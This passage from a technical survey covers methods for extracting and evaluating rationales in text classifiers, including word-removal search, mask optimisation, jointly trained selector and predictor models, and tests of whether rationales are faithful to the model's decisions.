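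Scaling text vectors to length 1 breaks this condition. Suppose a text consists of "charming", with a value of 0.8 and a contribution of 0.5, and "witty", with a value of 0.6 and a contribution of 0.45. If b is −0.7, the score is 0.25. Removing "charming", which contributes more, raises the value of "witty" to 1 and its contribution to 0.75, so the score stays positive at 0.05. Removing "witty" raises the contribution of "charming" only to 0.625, so the score falls to −0.075 and the class changes.

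Word pairs cause a similar problem. In "superb, deeply moving", suppose "superb" contributes 0.9, "deeply" and "moving" contribute 0.4 each, and the pair "deeply moving" contributes another 0.6, with b at −1.35. If the pair's contribution is split equally between its two words, "superb" ranks first with 0.9, and the other two words get 0.7 each. But removing "superb" only lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.05, which doesn't change the class. Removing "moving" also removes the pair, which lowers the score to −0.05 and changes the class.

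Martens and Provost's search program, SEDC, would find the right word in both of these cases because it recalculates the score for every removal. It first removes each word by itself. It then takes the removal that lowered the score most, tries removing each remaining word along with it, and continues in this way, skipping any combination that contains an explanation it has already found. For non-linear models, the program may miss smaller sets of words. Martens and Provost tested this by swapping words in and out of the sets it had found. This shortened fewer than 1% of the explanations, by one word each, and took up to two hours per explanation.

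They tried the method on 25,706 web pages, half of them with adult content. With a limit of 30 words, it found an explanation for 84% of the test pages that a linear SVM had labelled as adult, and the smallest explanation averaged 15.1 words. A non-linear SVM gave similar coverage (82%) with 11.1 words, but finding a first explanation took almost three minutes instead of a few seconds. Newsgroup posts needed far fewer words, with averages between 1.8 and 3.1 for a linear SVM across seven broad topics. A limit of ten words was enough to explain 89% to 98% of the posts.

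The words in the explanations varied so much from page to page that a short list for the whole classifier would have been of little use. Even the 2,000 highest-weighted words contained a complete explanation for fewer than half of the adult pages in a sample of 100.

The size of an explanation also depends on how much evidence the text contains. A page with 40 strong clues may need a long list because the classifier would assign the same label without most of them. Pages that the linear SVM wrongly labelled as adult needed an average of 9.2 words, compared with 15.3 for those it labelled correctly. This helps with finding errors, since the doubtful cases tend to have the shortest explanations.

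These sets never include opposing words such as "slow", because removing those would only make the classifier more certain. Some decisions also have no explanation of this kind. In the example classifier, a review without any known words gets only the constant, −0.3, as its score. It is therefore negative, but removing words can't make it positive. Martens and Provost accept this limit and mainly explain why a text belongs to a class of interest, such as adult content, rather than why it falls into the default class.

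### Choosing the length separately for each text

Chrysostomou and Aletras apply the idea of removing words to neural classifiers, but look for the largest change in the output, whether or not the class changes. They choose the length of the rationale, its type (top-k or contiguous) and the scoring method separately for each text, as follows:

1. Score the tokens with each of six methods, including LIME, attention and several based on gradients.
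2. For each method, form top-k and contiguous candidates of every length up to a maximum N.
3. Mask each candidate in the text, run the classifier again and measure how far its class probabilities have moved from those for the full text.
4. Keep the candidate that moved them most.

Increasing the length in steps of 2% of the text made the search about seven times faster on datasets with long texts. The maximum N was 10% of the text for clinical trial abstracts and 20% for the other three datasets, so a conventional percentage still limits the length. The average rationale shrank from 10% to 7% of the text in the abstracts, and from 20% to 15% or 16% in the other datasets.

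The next table compares using the best fixed combination of method, length and type for every text with choosing all three separately for each text. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the rationale is removed. Sufficiency is based on the fall when only the rationale is kept, reversed so that a smaller fall scores higher. Both are rescaled so that 1 is the best score.

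| Texts | Comprehensiveness, fixed | Comprehensiveness, per text | Sufficiency, fixed | Sufficiency, per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| News articles | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Clinical-trial abstracts | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.49 |
| Reading-comprehension passages | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

Comprehensiveness improved on all four datasets, but this is weak evidence of greater faithfulness because the method picks the rationale whose removal changes the output most, which is almost what comprehensiveness measures. Sufficiency is a more independent test, and it got worse on all four. Shorter rationales are part of the reason, as Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest. In the clinical abstracts, the choice between contiguous spans and scattered words mattered more. When the method chose the length and the scoring method but could use only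 contiguous spans, sufficiency was 0.76. It fell to 0.49 once scattered words were allowed, presumably because removing scattered words does more damage to a text, so the method picks them even though they mean less by themselves.

Choosing only the scoring method was more successful than choosing only the length. With length and type fixed, the selected top-k rationales had significantly better sufficiency than those from a single scoring method in 18 of 24 comparisons. Choosing only the length did not improve comprehensiveness for any scoring method in the film-review sentences.

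*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) takes the objection further by optimising the two measures directly. It uses beam search, which builds a solution step by step and keeps only the most promising partial solutions. Even the simplest version, which keeps only one partial solution at each step, beat LIME on these measures and was more than ten times faster. The paper concludes that anyone who accepts the measures as the standard of quality might as well optimise them. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) also searches for explanations that score well, but averages the scores over rationales of 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the text. Averaging makes the result less dependent on one value of k, but showing a reader a single rationale still requires choosing a length.

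### Searching for a mask

Newer methods search for all the words of a rationale together. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, give each word i a mask value λᵢ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 keeps the word, 0 replaces it with an uninformative padding token, and values in between mix the two. A second version of the text reverses the mask, so it contains what the first leaves out. The classifier itself stays unchanged while the search adjusts the mask to minimise

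−L(kept text) + L(left-out text) + α × (average of λ)² − β × (average of log σ)

L is the log probability of the class. The first term favours masks that keep enough evidence for the class, and the second penalises evidence left outside the rationale. The third keeps the rationale short. The last encourages neighbouring words to have similar mask values, so that the rationale consists of phrases. It uses an extra number σᵢ for each word, which controls how far the word's influence on the mask spreads to its neighbours.

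This search would add little for a linear classifier with 0/1 features. If L is the raw score and the last term is left out, keeping a word improves the first two terms by twice its contribution, regardless of which other words are kept. Apart from a possible borderline case, the best mask then keeps the words above a single cutoff, as an absolute threshold does. A search is more useful for neural networks, where the effect of one word can depend on the others.

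Brinner and Zarrieß tested the method on film reviews with a BERT classifier that was 96.5% accurate. The method matched the human rationales better than the others they tried, with a token-level F1 score of 0.473 against 0.436 for the next best. An estimate of Shapley values did better on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Leaving out the last term improved comprehensiveness slightly, from 0.518 to 0.535, but reduced the F1 score for matching whole human-marked passages from 0.163 to 0.091. Selecting readable phrases therefore made the rationales more plausible but slightly less faithful on one measure. The search is slow, taking two to three minutes per review on modern hardware.

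The mask values are continuous, so Brinner and Zarrieß still needed a threshold to decide how many words to include. They trained a small regression model to predict the percentage of words to include from the share of words scoring above 0.1, using the lengths of human rationales as targets. The weight α also affects the rationale's length, since a higher value penalizes each additional word more. Select-then-predict models often use a similar penalty, but apply it while the selector is learning which words to pass on.

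## Training a selector and a predictor together

A linear classifier can also select its rationale before it predicts. *Multi-level Structured Models for Document-level Sentiment Classification* (Yessenalina, Yue and Cardie, 2010), published six years before Lei and colleagues trained a neural selector, describes an SVM-based classifier that selects a few sentences of a document as part of predicting its label. The model's score is a weighted sum of features, but the selection of sentences helps determine the label, so whether a model is linear does not settle whether its explanation is post-hoc.

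### A linear classifier that selects sentences

Yessenalina and colleagues cared more about accuracy than explanations. Film reviews contain many sentences about the plot, which can mislead a classifier. When they trained and tested an SVM only on the passages that people had marked as reasons, it reached 97.44% accuracy, compared with 86.33% on the full reviews. They wanted some of this gain without anyone having to mark passages.

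Their model has two sets of weights. One measures a sentence's polarity, meaning how positive or negative it is, and the other its subjectivity, meaning whether it expresses an opinion at all. For a label y (+1 or −1) and a set of sentences s, the score is

F(y, s) = (1/N) × Σ (y × polarity of sentence j + subjectivity of sentence j)

The sum runs over the sentences in s, and N depends only on the document's length. The set can contain at most 30% of the sentences. The model finds the best set for each label and predicts the label whose set has the higher score.

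Suppose that a longer review contains these four sentences, that all others have negative scores for both labels, and that the limit is two.

| Sentence | Polarity | Subjectivity | Score for "positive" | Score for "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The acting is superb. | +0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| The plot drags. | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 1.1 |
| It was filmed in Prague. | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
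| The ending moved me. | +0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

The best set for "positive" contains the first and last sentences and totals 1.8 before division by N. The best set for "negative" contains only the complaint about the plot and totals 1.1. The label is therefore positive, and the first and last sentences are the rationale. The complaint still mattered, because a score above 1.8 for that sentence would have reversed the label, but the rationale omits it because it includes only evidence for the winning label.

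Training starts from a guess at the relevant sentences in each document. The procedure fits the weights to these sentences, uses the new weights to choose the sentences that best support each document's correct label, and repeats. A bad first guess can lead to a poor solution. On film reviews, accuracy was 87.22% when training started from random sentences, 89.72% from the last 30% of each review, and 91.28% from sentences chosen by an existing sentiment tool. An ordinary SVM reached 88.56%.

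Yessenalina and colleagues added a term that scores the whole document, so that training would depend less on the first guess. Accuracy with the sentiment tool's guesses rose to 92.50%, but the term also lets unselected sentences contribute directly to the score. This version also predicted votes from speeches in the US Congress more accurately than an ordinary SVM (77.67% against 70.00%).

### A sampled mask

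Lei and colleagues used neural networks for both modules and let the selector choose single words. For each review, training works as follows:

1. The selector reads the review in both directions and gives every token a probability of selection.
2. The program draws a 0 or 1 for each token with these probabilities. The resulting list of 0s and 1s is the mask.
3. The predictor receives only the tokens with a 1 and predicts the rating.
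4. The program computes a cost from the prediction and the mask, and adjusts both modules to lower it.

For a mask z, the cost is

cost(z) = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The second term adds a penalty of λ₁ for each selected token. The third adds a penalty of λ₂ for each switch between selected and unselected tokens, which favours phrases over scattered words. Lei and colleagues tried values of λ₁ from 0.0002 to 0.0004 and set λ₂ to twice λ₁.

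With λ₁ at 0.0003, the penalty for selecting a ten-word phrase in the middle of a review is 10 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0042. The penalty for ten isolated words is 0.015, because they cause 20 switches between selected and unselected words instead of two. Selecting all of an average review of 145 words adds a penalty of about 0.0435, which is five times the mean squared error of the paper's best network that read the full text. Selecting a phrase lowers the total loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than the penalty it adds.

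One version of the selector reads the text, then selects each token independently of the others. A second version adds a recurrent layer that tracks earlier selections, so it can learn to continue a phrase or avoid choosing the same word again. It learned faster, but the final results were similar.

### The gradient and its noise

Since the mask is random, training minimises the expected value of the objective, an average over all possible masks weighted by their probabilities. A 145-word review has 2¹⁴⁵ masks, more than 10⁴³, so the program can't sum over them all. It also can't differentiate through a single drawn mask, because a small change in a probability usually leaves every 0 and 1 unchanged.

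Lei and colleagues get around this by rewriting the gradient of the expected cost with respect to the selector's parameters:

∇ E[cost(z)] = Σ cost(z) ∇p(z)

= Σ cost(z) p(z) ∇log p(z)

= E[cost(z) ∇log p(z)]

The sums run over all masks. The first line holds because the selector affects the cost only through the mask it produces, and the second because ∇log p(z) equals ∇p(z)/p(z). The last line is an average over masks drawn from the selector, so a few draws are enough to estimate it. This is the REINFORCE method from reinforcement learning. The predictor doesn't need this method, because its gradient can be computed in the usual way for each drawn mask.

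The estimate is correct on average, but a single draw can be far off. Suppose a text has two words, "superb" and "the", each with a selection probability of 0.5. The loss is 0.1 if the mask includes "superb" and 0.5 if it doesn't, and "the" makes no difference. If a logistic function turns each word's score into its probability, the estimated gradient for that score is loss × (z − 0.5), where z is 1 if the mask includes the word and 0 if it doesn't. Training moves the score in the opposite direction to the gradient.

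| Selected words | Cost | Gradient for "superb" | Gradient for "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| superb, the | 0.1 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| superb | 0.1 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| the | 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| none | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Average | 0.3 | −0.10 | 0 |

On average, training correctly makes "superb" more likely to be selected and leaves the probability of selecting "the" unchanged. But whenever a draw includes "superb", the gradient estimate is positive, so the update makes the word less likely to be selected next time, even though selecting it was right. The probability of selecting "the", which is irrelevant, rises or falls with every draw. In a real review, well over a hundred words share a single loss, so the estimate for each word also depends on which other words happened to be drawn.

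A common remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average cost, from the cost of each draw. This doesn't change the average gradient. With a baseline of 0.3, the gradient for "superb" is −0.10 in all four rows, but for "the" it still varies between −0.10 and +0.10. Lei and colleagues left such remedies for later work.

Lei and colleagues' selectors nevertheless did well on the beer reviews, after poor results early in training. They selected 7% to 14% of the words, and 79% to 96% of the selected words were in sentences about the right aspect. The training data probably helped. Ratings for different aspects are correlated, so the researchers trained on reviews in which the other ratings were poor predictors of the target rating, which left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect.

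### Masks that allow ordinary gradients

Later methods avoid REINFORCE by making the mask a smooth function of the selector's output and some separately drawn random noise. The gradient can then pass from the predictor through the mask to the selector. One such method, Gumbel-softmax, computes a token's mask value from its selection probability p as

z = σ((log(p/(1 − p)) + g₁ − g₀)/τ)

Here σ is the logistic function, g₁ and g₀ are random draws from the Gumbel distribution, and τ is a setting called the temperature. The value of z is above 0.5 with probability p, so rounding it gives 1 with the same probability as an ordinary draw. For a token with p = 0.8 and a noise difference of −1, z is 0.60 at a temperature of 1 and 0.98 at a temperature of 0.1.

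A low temperature brings the mask values close to 0 or 1, but makes most gradients tiny and a few very large. The values also never reach exactly 0, so the predictor can still receive some information about the tokens that are supposed to be missing. Some implementations therefore round the mask for the predictor and use the unrounded values only to compute the gradient, which makes the gradient an approximation.

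Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, designed a distribution called HardKuma that does produce exact 0s and 1s. It starts from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which covers the values between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters, a and b. The selector outputs a and b for each token. The mask value then comes from three steps, starting with a random number u between 0 and 1:

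k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

t = −0.1 + 1.2k

z = t, clipped to lie between 0 and 1

The second step stretches the range to between −0.1 and 1.1. The third sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With a = b = 0.5, for example, a u of 0.1 gives z = 0, a u of 0.5 gives 0.575 and a u of 0.9 gives 1. With these parameters, about 16% of draws are exactly 0, 21% are exactly 1 and the rest lie in between.

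When a value is clipped to 0 or 1, a small change in t doesn't move it, so it passes no gradient back from the prediction. The selector gets that gradient only from tokens whose values fall between 0 and 1. It gets a gradient for length from every token, because the probability of an exact 0 has a simple formula. Summing each token's probability of being nonzero gives the expected number of selected tokens without sampling.

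Bastings and colleagues use this expected number to aim for a given share of the text. They minimise

prediction loss + λ × (expected share selected − target share)

and adjust λ during training, raising it when the selector keeps too much and lowering it when it keeps too little. In Lei and colleagues' method, λ₁ stays fixed and the researcher has to find a suitable value by trial and error.

The next table gives the percentage of selected words that lay in sentences about the right aspect of the beer. All three methods selected 13% or 14% of the words for look, and 7% for smell and feel. The attention model keeps the words with the highest attention weights.

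| Method | Look | Smell | Feel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Sampled mask (Lei and colleagues) | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| HardKuma | 98.1 | 96.8 | 89.8 |

HardKuma sorted single sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive, with 45.8% accuracy while using about 40% of the text. A sampled mask reached 42.2%, and a network that used all of the text reached 47.4%. HardKuma also dropped relatively more of the words that people had rated as neutral.

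At test time, the model sets each word's mask to the most likely of three outcomes: 0, 1 or a value in between. If the third is most likely, it multiplies the word's vector by an average value. A plain highlight therefore doesn't show that a word may have reached the predictor at only part of its strength.

### A budget for sentences

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, found REINFORCE unstable and used Gumbel-softmax to select whole sentences. They also changed the penalty. The information bottleneck is a principle for compressing an input while keeping what is needed to predict the label. They derive from it the objective

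prediction loss + β Σ KL(pⱼ, π)

Here pⱼ is the probability of selecting sentence j, and π is a target such as 0.2. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which equals pⱼ log(pⱼ/π) + (1 − pⱼ) log((1 − pⱼ)/(1 − π)). It is 0 when pⱼ equals π and grows as pⱼ moves away from π in either direction.

With a target of 0.2, the penalty is 1.61 for a sentence that is certain to be selected and 0.22 for one that is certain to be dropped. In a ten-sentence text, selecting exactly two sentences with certainty gives a total penalty of 5.0, while giving all ten a probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of zero. A penalty on expected length would be the same in both cases. The bottleneck penalty increases with any departure from the target, and better predictions must offset that increase.

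Paranjape and colleagues compared it with a length penalty that applies only when the selection is above the target. The table shows the average share of sentences each method selected when the researchers drew masks from the trained selectors.

| Task | Target | Length penalty | Bottleneck penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims against Wikipedia (FEVER) | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
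| Film reviews | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Clinical trials | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The bottleneck penalty stayed close to the target and scored higher than the other method on all five tasks, by 0.4 to 2.2 F1 points. For these scores, both methods kept a fixed share of the highest-ranked sentences, so the differences can't come from the length of the test rationales. One possible reason for the differences is that a predictor trained on 4% of the sentences is poorly prepared for 20% at test time.

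### Selection without random draws

Guerreiro and Martins (2021), in *SPECTRA*, remove the randomness altogether. Their selector gives every token a score sᵢ, and an optimisation step finds the mask that maximises

Σ sᵢzᵢ + r Σ zᵢzᵢ₊₁ − ½ Σ zᵢ²

subject to a budget B for the sum of the mask values. The second term rewards the selection of neighbouring tokens. The last makes the mask change gradually with the scores, so that exact gradients are available, while still setting many values to 0.

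The scores in the earlier example were +1.2 for "great", +0.4 for "acting", −0.8 for "slow", −0.1 for "plot" and +0.9 for "moving". With a budget of 2 and no reward for neighbours, the best mask values are 1 for "great", 0.25 for "acting", 0.75 for "moving" and 0 for the other two. Because the budget limits the sum of the mask values, three words can have nonzero values, whereas a top-2 rule would keep only "great" and "moving".

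Guerreiro and Martins trained each method five times from different random starting points. The table gives averages, with the lowest and highest results in brackets. The hotel column shows the F1 score for classifying reviews, and the beer column shows the F1 score for overlap with human-marked passages. For the first three methods, the researchers cut each rationale to a fixed number of top-scoring words.

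| Method | Hotel reviews, classification | Beer reviews, overlap |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.66 (0.62–0.69) | 0.19 (0.13–0.30) |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 0.56 (0.34–0.64) | 0.17 (0.14–0.19) |
| Gumbel-softmax | 0.83 (0.73–0.92) | 0.27 (0.14–0.39) |
| HardKuma | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) | 0.37 (0.00–0.90) |
| SPECTRA | 0.91 (0.90–0.92) | 0.61 (0.56–0.68) |

SPECTRA's results varied least on the hotel task, and its worst run on the beer reviews beat the average of every other method in the table. The scores for overlap with human marks partly depend on how the test was made, because people had marked whole sentences and SPECTRA favours neighbouring words. On the hotel reviews, HardKuma's rationales overlapped more, at 0.52 against 0.37. Gumbel-softmax did better than REINFORCE on hotel reviews but worse on news articles, where its F1 score was 0.78 compared with 0.92.

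### One sentence at a time

If a rationale is a single sentence, there are few enough candidates to try them all. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, use one BERT network both to select and to predict. It classifies one sentence of a document at a time, along with the question or claim if there is one. It also makes one prediction without any sentence, because some claims can be judged without evidence. The network's confidence for a sentence is the highest class score, before the scores are converted into probabilities. The final prediction comes from the sentence with the highest confidence.

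The total training loss is a weighted average of the losses for each sentence, with more confident predictions given more weight. Suppose one sentence has a loss of 0.1 and a confidence of 3, and another has a loss of 2.0 and a confidence of 1. At a temperature of 1, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the total loss is 0.33. Swapping the confidences would raise the total to 1.77. The network can therefore lower the loss by being more confident about the sentences from which it predicts well. The weights must add up to 1 because otherwise the network could keep lowering the loss by making every confidence more negative.

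The method suits tasks in which one sentence can be enough to determine the label. On FEVER it was 90.1% accurate, compared with 90.2% for a BERT model given the whole document. On film reviews it was only 60.6% accurate, compared with 90.1% for BERT. Glockner and colleagues attribute this gap partly to the small training set, but mainly to the reviews containing evidence for both labels. A sentence of praise in a negative review can lead the model to confidently predict the wrong label.

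Different starting points also led to very different selections. On MultiRC, where human rationales always span several sentences, an average of 34.6% of the selected sentences were part of the human rationales, with a standard deviation of 24.5 points over three runs. Accuracy varied much less, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points, so runs with similar accuracy can select very different rationales.

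### How the length of a rationale is set

Showing the top ten words in a linear classifier's ranked list instead of the top three doesn't change the label. In a select-then-predict model, the predictor would receive the seven extra words, which could change the label. The predictor is also trained on selections of a certain length, so making the rationale much longer or shorter usually requires retraining.

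The methods also differ in how they control rationale length. Lei and colleagues' penalty is the same for every selected word, so a text with a lot of useful evidence can get a longer rationale, and the average length is known only after training. HardKuma's constraint sets the average share of words selected but lets individual texts vary. SPECTRA's budget applies to each text separately, so a text with widely spread evidence can't exceed it even if other texts need fewer words.

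These methods often use a threshold again at test time. Paranjape and colleagues rank sentences by selection probability and keep the top π per cent. This is the same fixed-share rule used in post-hoc explanation, and it has the same weakness. The difference is that the cut comes before the prediction.

### Why training collapses

According to Mendez Guzman and colleagues, both REINFORCE and the smooth alternatives complicate training and need careful tuning, and the results can be unstable. A common failure is that the selector keeps the whole text or none of it. Guerreiro and Martins saw this with REINFORCE and Gumbel-softmax, so they imposed a fixed rationale length on these methods. Some of their HardKuma runs also ended with empty rationales, which explains the overlap score of 0.00 in the table. Bastings and colleagues also applied their constraint on the share of selected text to models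 with sampled 0/1 masks, but training became unstable and the selector sometimes kept every word.

Interaction between the two modules during training can easily cause this failure. At the start, the predictor hasn't learned to use any words, so selecting them does little to reduce the error, while the penalty applies from the first step. If the penalty is too high, the selector learns to drop every word. The predictor then sees only empty texts and learns to output the average rating. After that, selecting a useful word doesn't reduce the error, because the predictor never learned to use it. If the penalty is too low, the selector drops few words, and the model becomes an ordinary classifier.

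Jain and colleagues avoid the problem by training the two modules separately. Joint training can also fail less visibly, when the selector encodes the label in its choice of tokens.

### Newer training objectives

Training a selector only for good predictions does little to make it select all the evidence. Brinner and Zarrieß describe a 2019 method that adds a second predictor, trained to predict the label from the words the selector leaves out. The selector learns to make this predictor fail by moving the remaining evidence into the rationale.

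*Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Its example is a restaurant review with two clauses of praise, one about delicious food and one about liking it very much. If each clause adds 2 to the score of a logistic classifier that starts at 0, the first reduces the loss from 0.693 to 0.127 and the second from 0.127 to 0.018, so a selector that has found one clause gains little from finding the other.

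To test this on real reviews, they replaced part of each human-marked passage with random words from the same review and fed the result to a trained predictor. Once over 60% of the words were genuine, the loss fell more slowly, but the norm (length) of the vector the predictor computes before its final layer grew faster. Earlier research had found that networks tend to produce longer vectors for inputs similar to what they have learned than for unfamiliar ones.

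Liu and colleagues therefore train the selector to minimise −log(norm), while the predictor still minimises cross-entropy. Further penalties keep the share of text selected near a target and discourage breaks in the selection. The table shows the F1 score for overlap with human-marked passages when about 15% of the text is selected.

| Reviews and aspect | Cross-entropy | Norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
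| Beer, look | 66.5 | 72.7 | 75.2 |
| Beer, smell | 65.8 | 68.7 | 71.3 |
| Hotel, service | 46.8 | 48.6 | 49.5 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 35.6 | 39.8 | 40.4 |

The norm also raised accuracy on all four datasets, for example from 81.7% to 86.9% for the smell of beer. Combining it with cross-entropy may work best because cross-entropy gives stronger guidance early in training and the norm does so later. But the overlap scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. If a text has two relevant clauses and the predictor needs only one, a rationale with only that clause is a faithful account of the predictor's input, even though people would mark both. The norm also doesn't use the label, so the selector depends on the predictor having learned the right features.

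*Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) argues against using human marks as the standard, because a model can learn clues that people wouldn't mark, like the agency's name in the news articles. It trains smaller select-then-predict models with the help of a teacher model (knowledge distillation) and judges them by their accuracy at a given rationale length. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) still aims to produce a prediction and its rationale in a single pass, but makes the whole training process differentiable.

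*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) adds a third module to deal with meaningless patterns that the selector itself has linked to the label. This module searches each text for tokens that make the predictor choose a wrong class. The predictor then learns to give every class the same probability for those tokens, so it can no longer rely on them. In the experiments with the norm objective, this method matched the human marks slightly better than ordinary training on all four datasets, but less well than the norm objective.

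## What the selection guarantee covers and how it fails

A select-then-predict model's prediction for a text x is p(s(x)), where s(x) is the selection that the selector s makes from x, and p is the predictor. Two texts with the same selection therefore always get the same prediction. Liu and colleagues call this the certification of exclusion, because an unselected token cannot contribute to the predictor's computation. The guarantee follows from the model's construction and needs no experiment, but it requires a mask that sets unselected tokens to exactly zero.

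In the film-review example, the selector passed "acting is superb" and "moved me" to the predictor, but not the complaint that the plot drags. Replacing "drags" with "races" can't change the prediction as long as the selection stays the same. But the selector reads "drags", so it may choose other words after the replacement. The remark about the plot can therefore affect the label without reaching the predictor. The guarantee doesn't cover this effect, and the rationale doesn't show why the selector chose these words.

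Many models replace unselected tokens with zeros and leave the selected ones in place, so the predictor receives the positions and number of the selected tokens as well as the words themselves.

### Selecting "very" to report "very good"

Camburu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy model that rates films from 0 to 1.

| The text contains | Selected word | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| "very good" | very | 1 |
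| "not good" | not | 0.1 |
| "good" in any other phrase | good | 0.8 |
| none of these | none | 0.5 |

The word "good" matters in the first three rows, but the selector passes it on only in the third. In the first row it selects "very", which the predictor interprets as "very good". The guarantee still holds because the predictor received only "very", but the rationale omits half of the evidence. Camburu and colleagues call this a handshake. It is a case of signalling through the selection, in which the choice of tokens carries information that the tokens themselves don't.

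To find texts without such signals, they run the selector again on its own selection and keep a text only if the second run returns the same tokens. "The movie was very good" fails this test. The first run selects "very", but "very" alone contains none of the phrases in the table, so the second run selects nothing and the prediction falls from 1 to 0.5.

Camburu and colleagues base their proof on the idea that if an unselected token influences the prediction, deleting it should change the prediction. Deleting all the unselected tokens leaves s(x), for which the model predicts p(s(s(x))). If s(s(x)) = s(x), this equals the original prediction, p(s(x)), so they conclude that the unselected tokens contributed nothing.

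The last step can fail because the effects of two deleted words can cancel out. Suppose a selector picks "great" unless the text contains "bad" without "not" before it, in which case it picks "the" to signal a negative label. It selects "great" from "great acting, and the plot is not bad", and selects it again from "great" alone, so the text passes the test. But deleting only "not" would switch the selection to "the" and reverse the label. The test can also reject harmless texts, for example when the second run drops an article at the edge of a phrase and the prediction hardly changes.

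Camburu and colleagues applied the test to the models that Lei and colleagues had designed for beer reviews. It rejected 15.9% of the reviews for look, 39.2% for feel and 72.0% for smell.

For the remaining reviews, they had a neural network and a set of words they took to be irrelevant to its predictions, so they used these reviews to test explanation methods. They also needed clearly relevant words, so they kept only reviews with at least one selected word whose removal changed the predicted rating by at least 0.1. This left about 23% of the original reviews for look, 12% for smell and 20% for feel.

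The test covered LIME, SHAP and L2X. L2X trains a selector to pick a fixed number of words from which a second network can predict the output. The table gives the percentage of reviews in which each method ranked an unselected word first, and the percentage in which it ranked any unselected word above a clearly relevant one.

| Method | Unselected word first: look | Smell | Feel | Any such error: look | Smell | Feel |
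|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4.2 | 14.8 | 2.9 | 24.4 | 32.1 | 13.9 |
| SHAP | 4.7 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 16.8 | 13.5 | 9.2 |
| L2X | 6.6 | 13.0 | 12.8 | 28.9 | 31.6 | 29.8 |

In one review, "gorgeous" was the only clearly relevant word, but L2X didn't rank it among the top 13. It ranked "taste", "great", "mouthfeel" and "lacing" highest, which many readers would have found plausible.

Some of the errors counted against LIME and SHAP may not be real. Both methods measure a word's effect across many shortened versions of the text, and deleting only some of the unselected words can change the selection, as in the "not bad" example. Camburu and colleagues acknowledge that their test suits methods that look for a sufficient set of words, which L2X does but LIME and SHAP do not.

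### Predicting from the discarded text

Sometimes the selected tokens have no bearing on the label. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) calls this degeneration. In its simplest example, the selector picks the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The rationale is as short as possible and the predictor is always right, but the selected words don't explain the label.

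One of Yu and colleagues' own models came close to this. Given a negative review of a beer that looked "pretty gross, actually, like swamp water", it selected ". looks", "no" and "no". This model first predicts the label from the full text, then gives that label to the selector as an extra input. They added the step to improve accuracy, but it also lets the selector signal the predicted label through the words it picks.

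Such a selector leaves the real evidence in the discarded text. Yu and colleagues therefore add a third module, a second predictor for the discarded text like the one mentioned in the previous section, and make the selector pay a penalty of

max(predictor's loss − third module's loss + h, 0)

where h is the required gap between the two losses. With h = 0.4, a predictor loss of 0.2 and a third-module loss of 0.3, the penalty is 0.3. It disappears once the selector has moved enough evidence into the rationale to raise the third module's loss to 0.6.

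The next table shows results for beer appearance. Precision is the percentage of the model's selected words that lie in passages people marked, and recall is the percentage of words in those passages that the model selected. A classifier that read the full text was 87.59% accurate.

| Method | Accuracy, 10% selected | Precision, 10% selected | Recall, 20% selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | 82.05 | 86.14 | 79.98 |
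| With third module | 83.45 | 86.54 | 85.16 |
| Label predicted first | 87.10 | 68.37 | 59.63 |
| Label predicted first, with third module | 86.16 | 85.67 | 79.40 |

Predicting the label first brought accuracy close to that of the full-text classifier but made the rationales much worse. The third module restored most of the lost rationale quality and lowered accuracy by about one point.

Adding the third module did not move all the evidence into the rationale. In a harder version of the task, which used only the reviews' sentences about appearance and rationales of about eight words, a classifier trained on the discarded words was still 73.6% accurate, compared with 85.8% without the third module and 74.6% for Lei and colleagues' method. People who saw only the discarded words guessed the label correctly 58.0% of the time, compared with 63.5% for Lei and colleagues' method.

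Yu and colleagues also prove that a selection minimises their training objective if it is short, sufficient for the prediction and leaves little evidence in the discarded text. But a selection can meet all these conditions and still signal the selector's own verdict to the predictor. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a selector that passes on all the relevant evidence, plus the first word of the text if its verdict is positive or the first two if it is negative. The predictor can ignore the evidence and use only this signal. The discarded text contains nothing useful to the third module, and the selected evidence makes the rationale look more reasonable.

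### A selector that nobody understands

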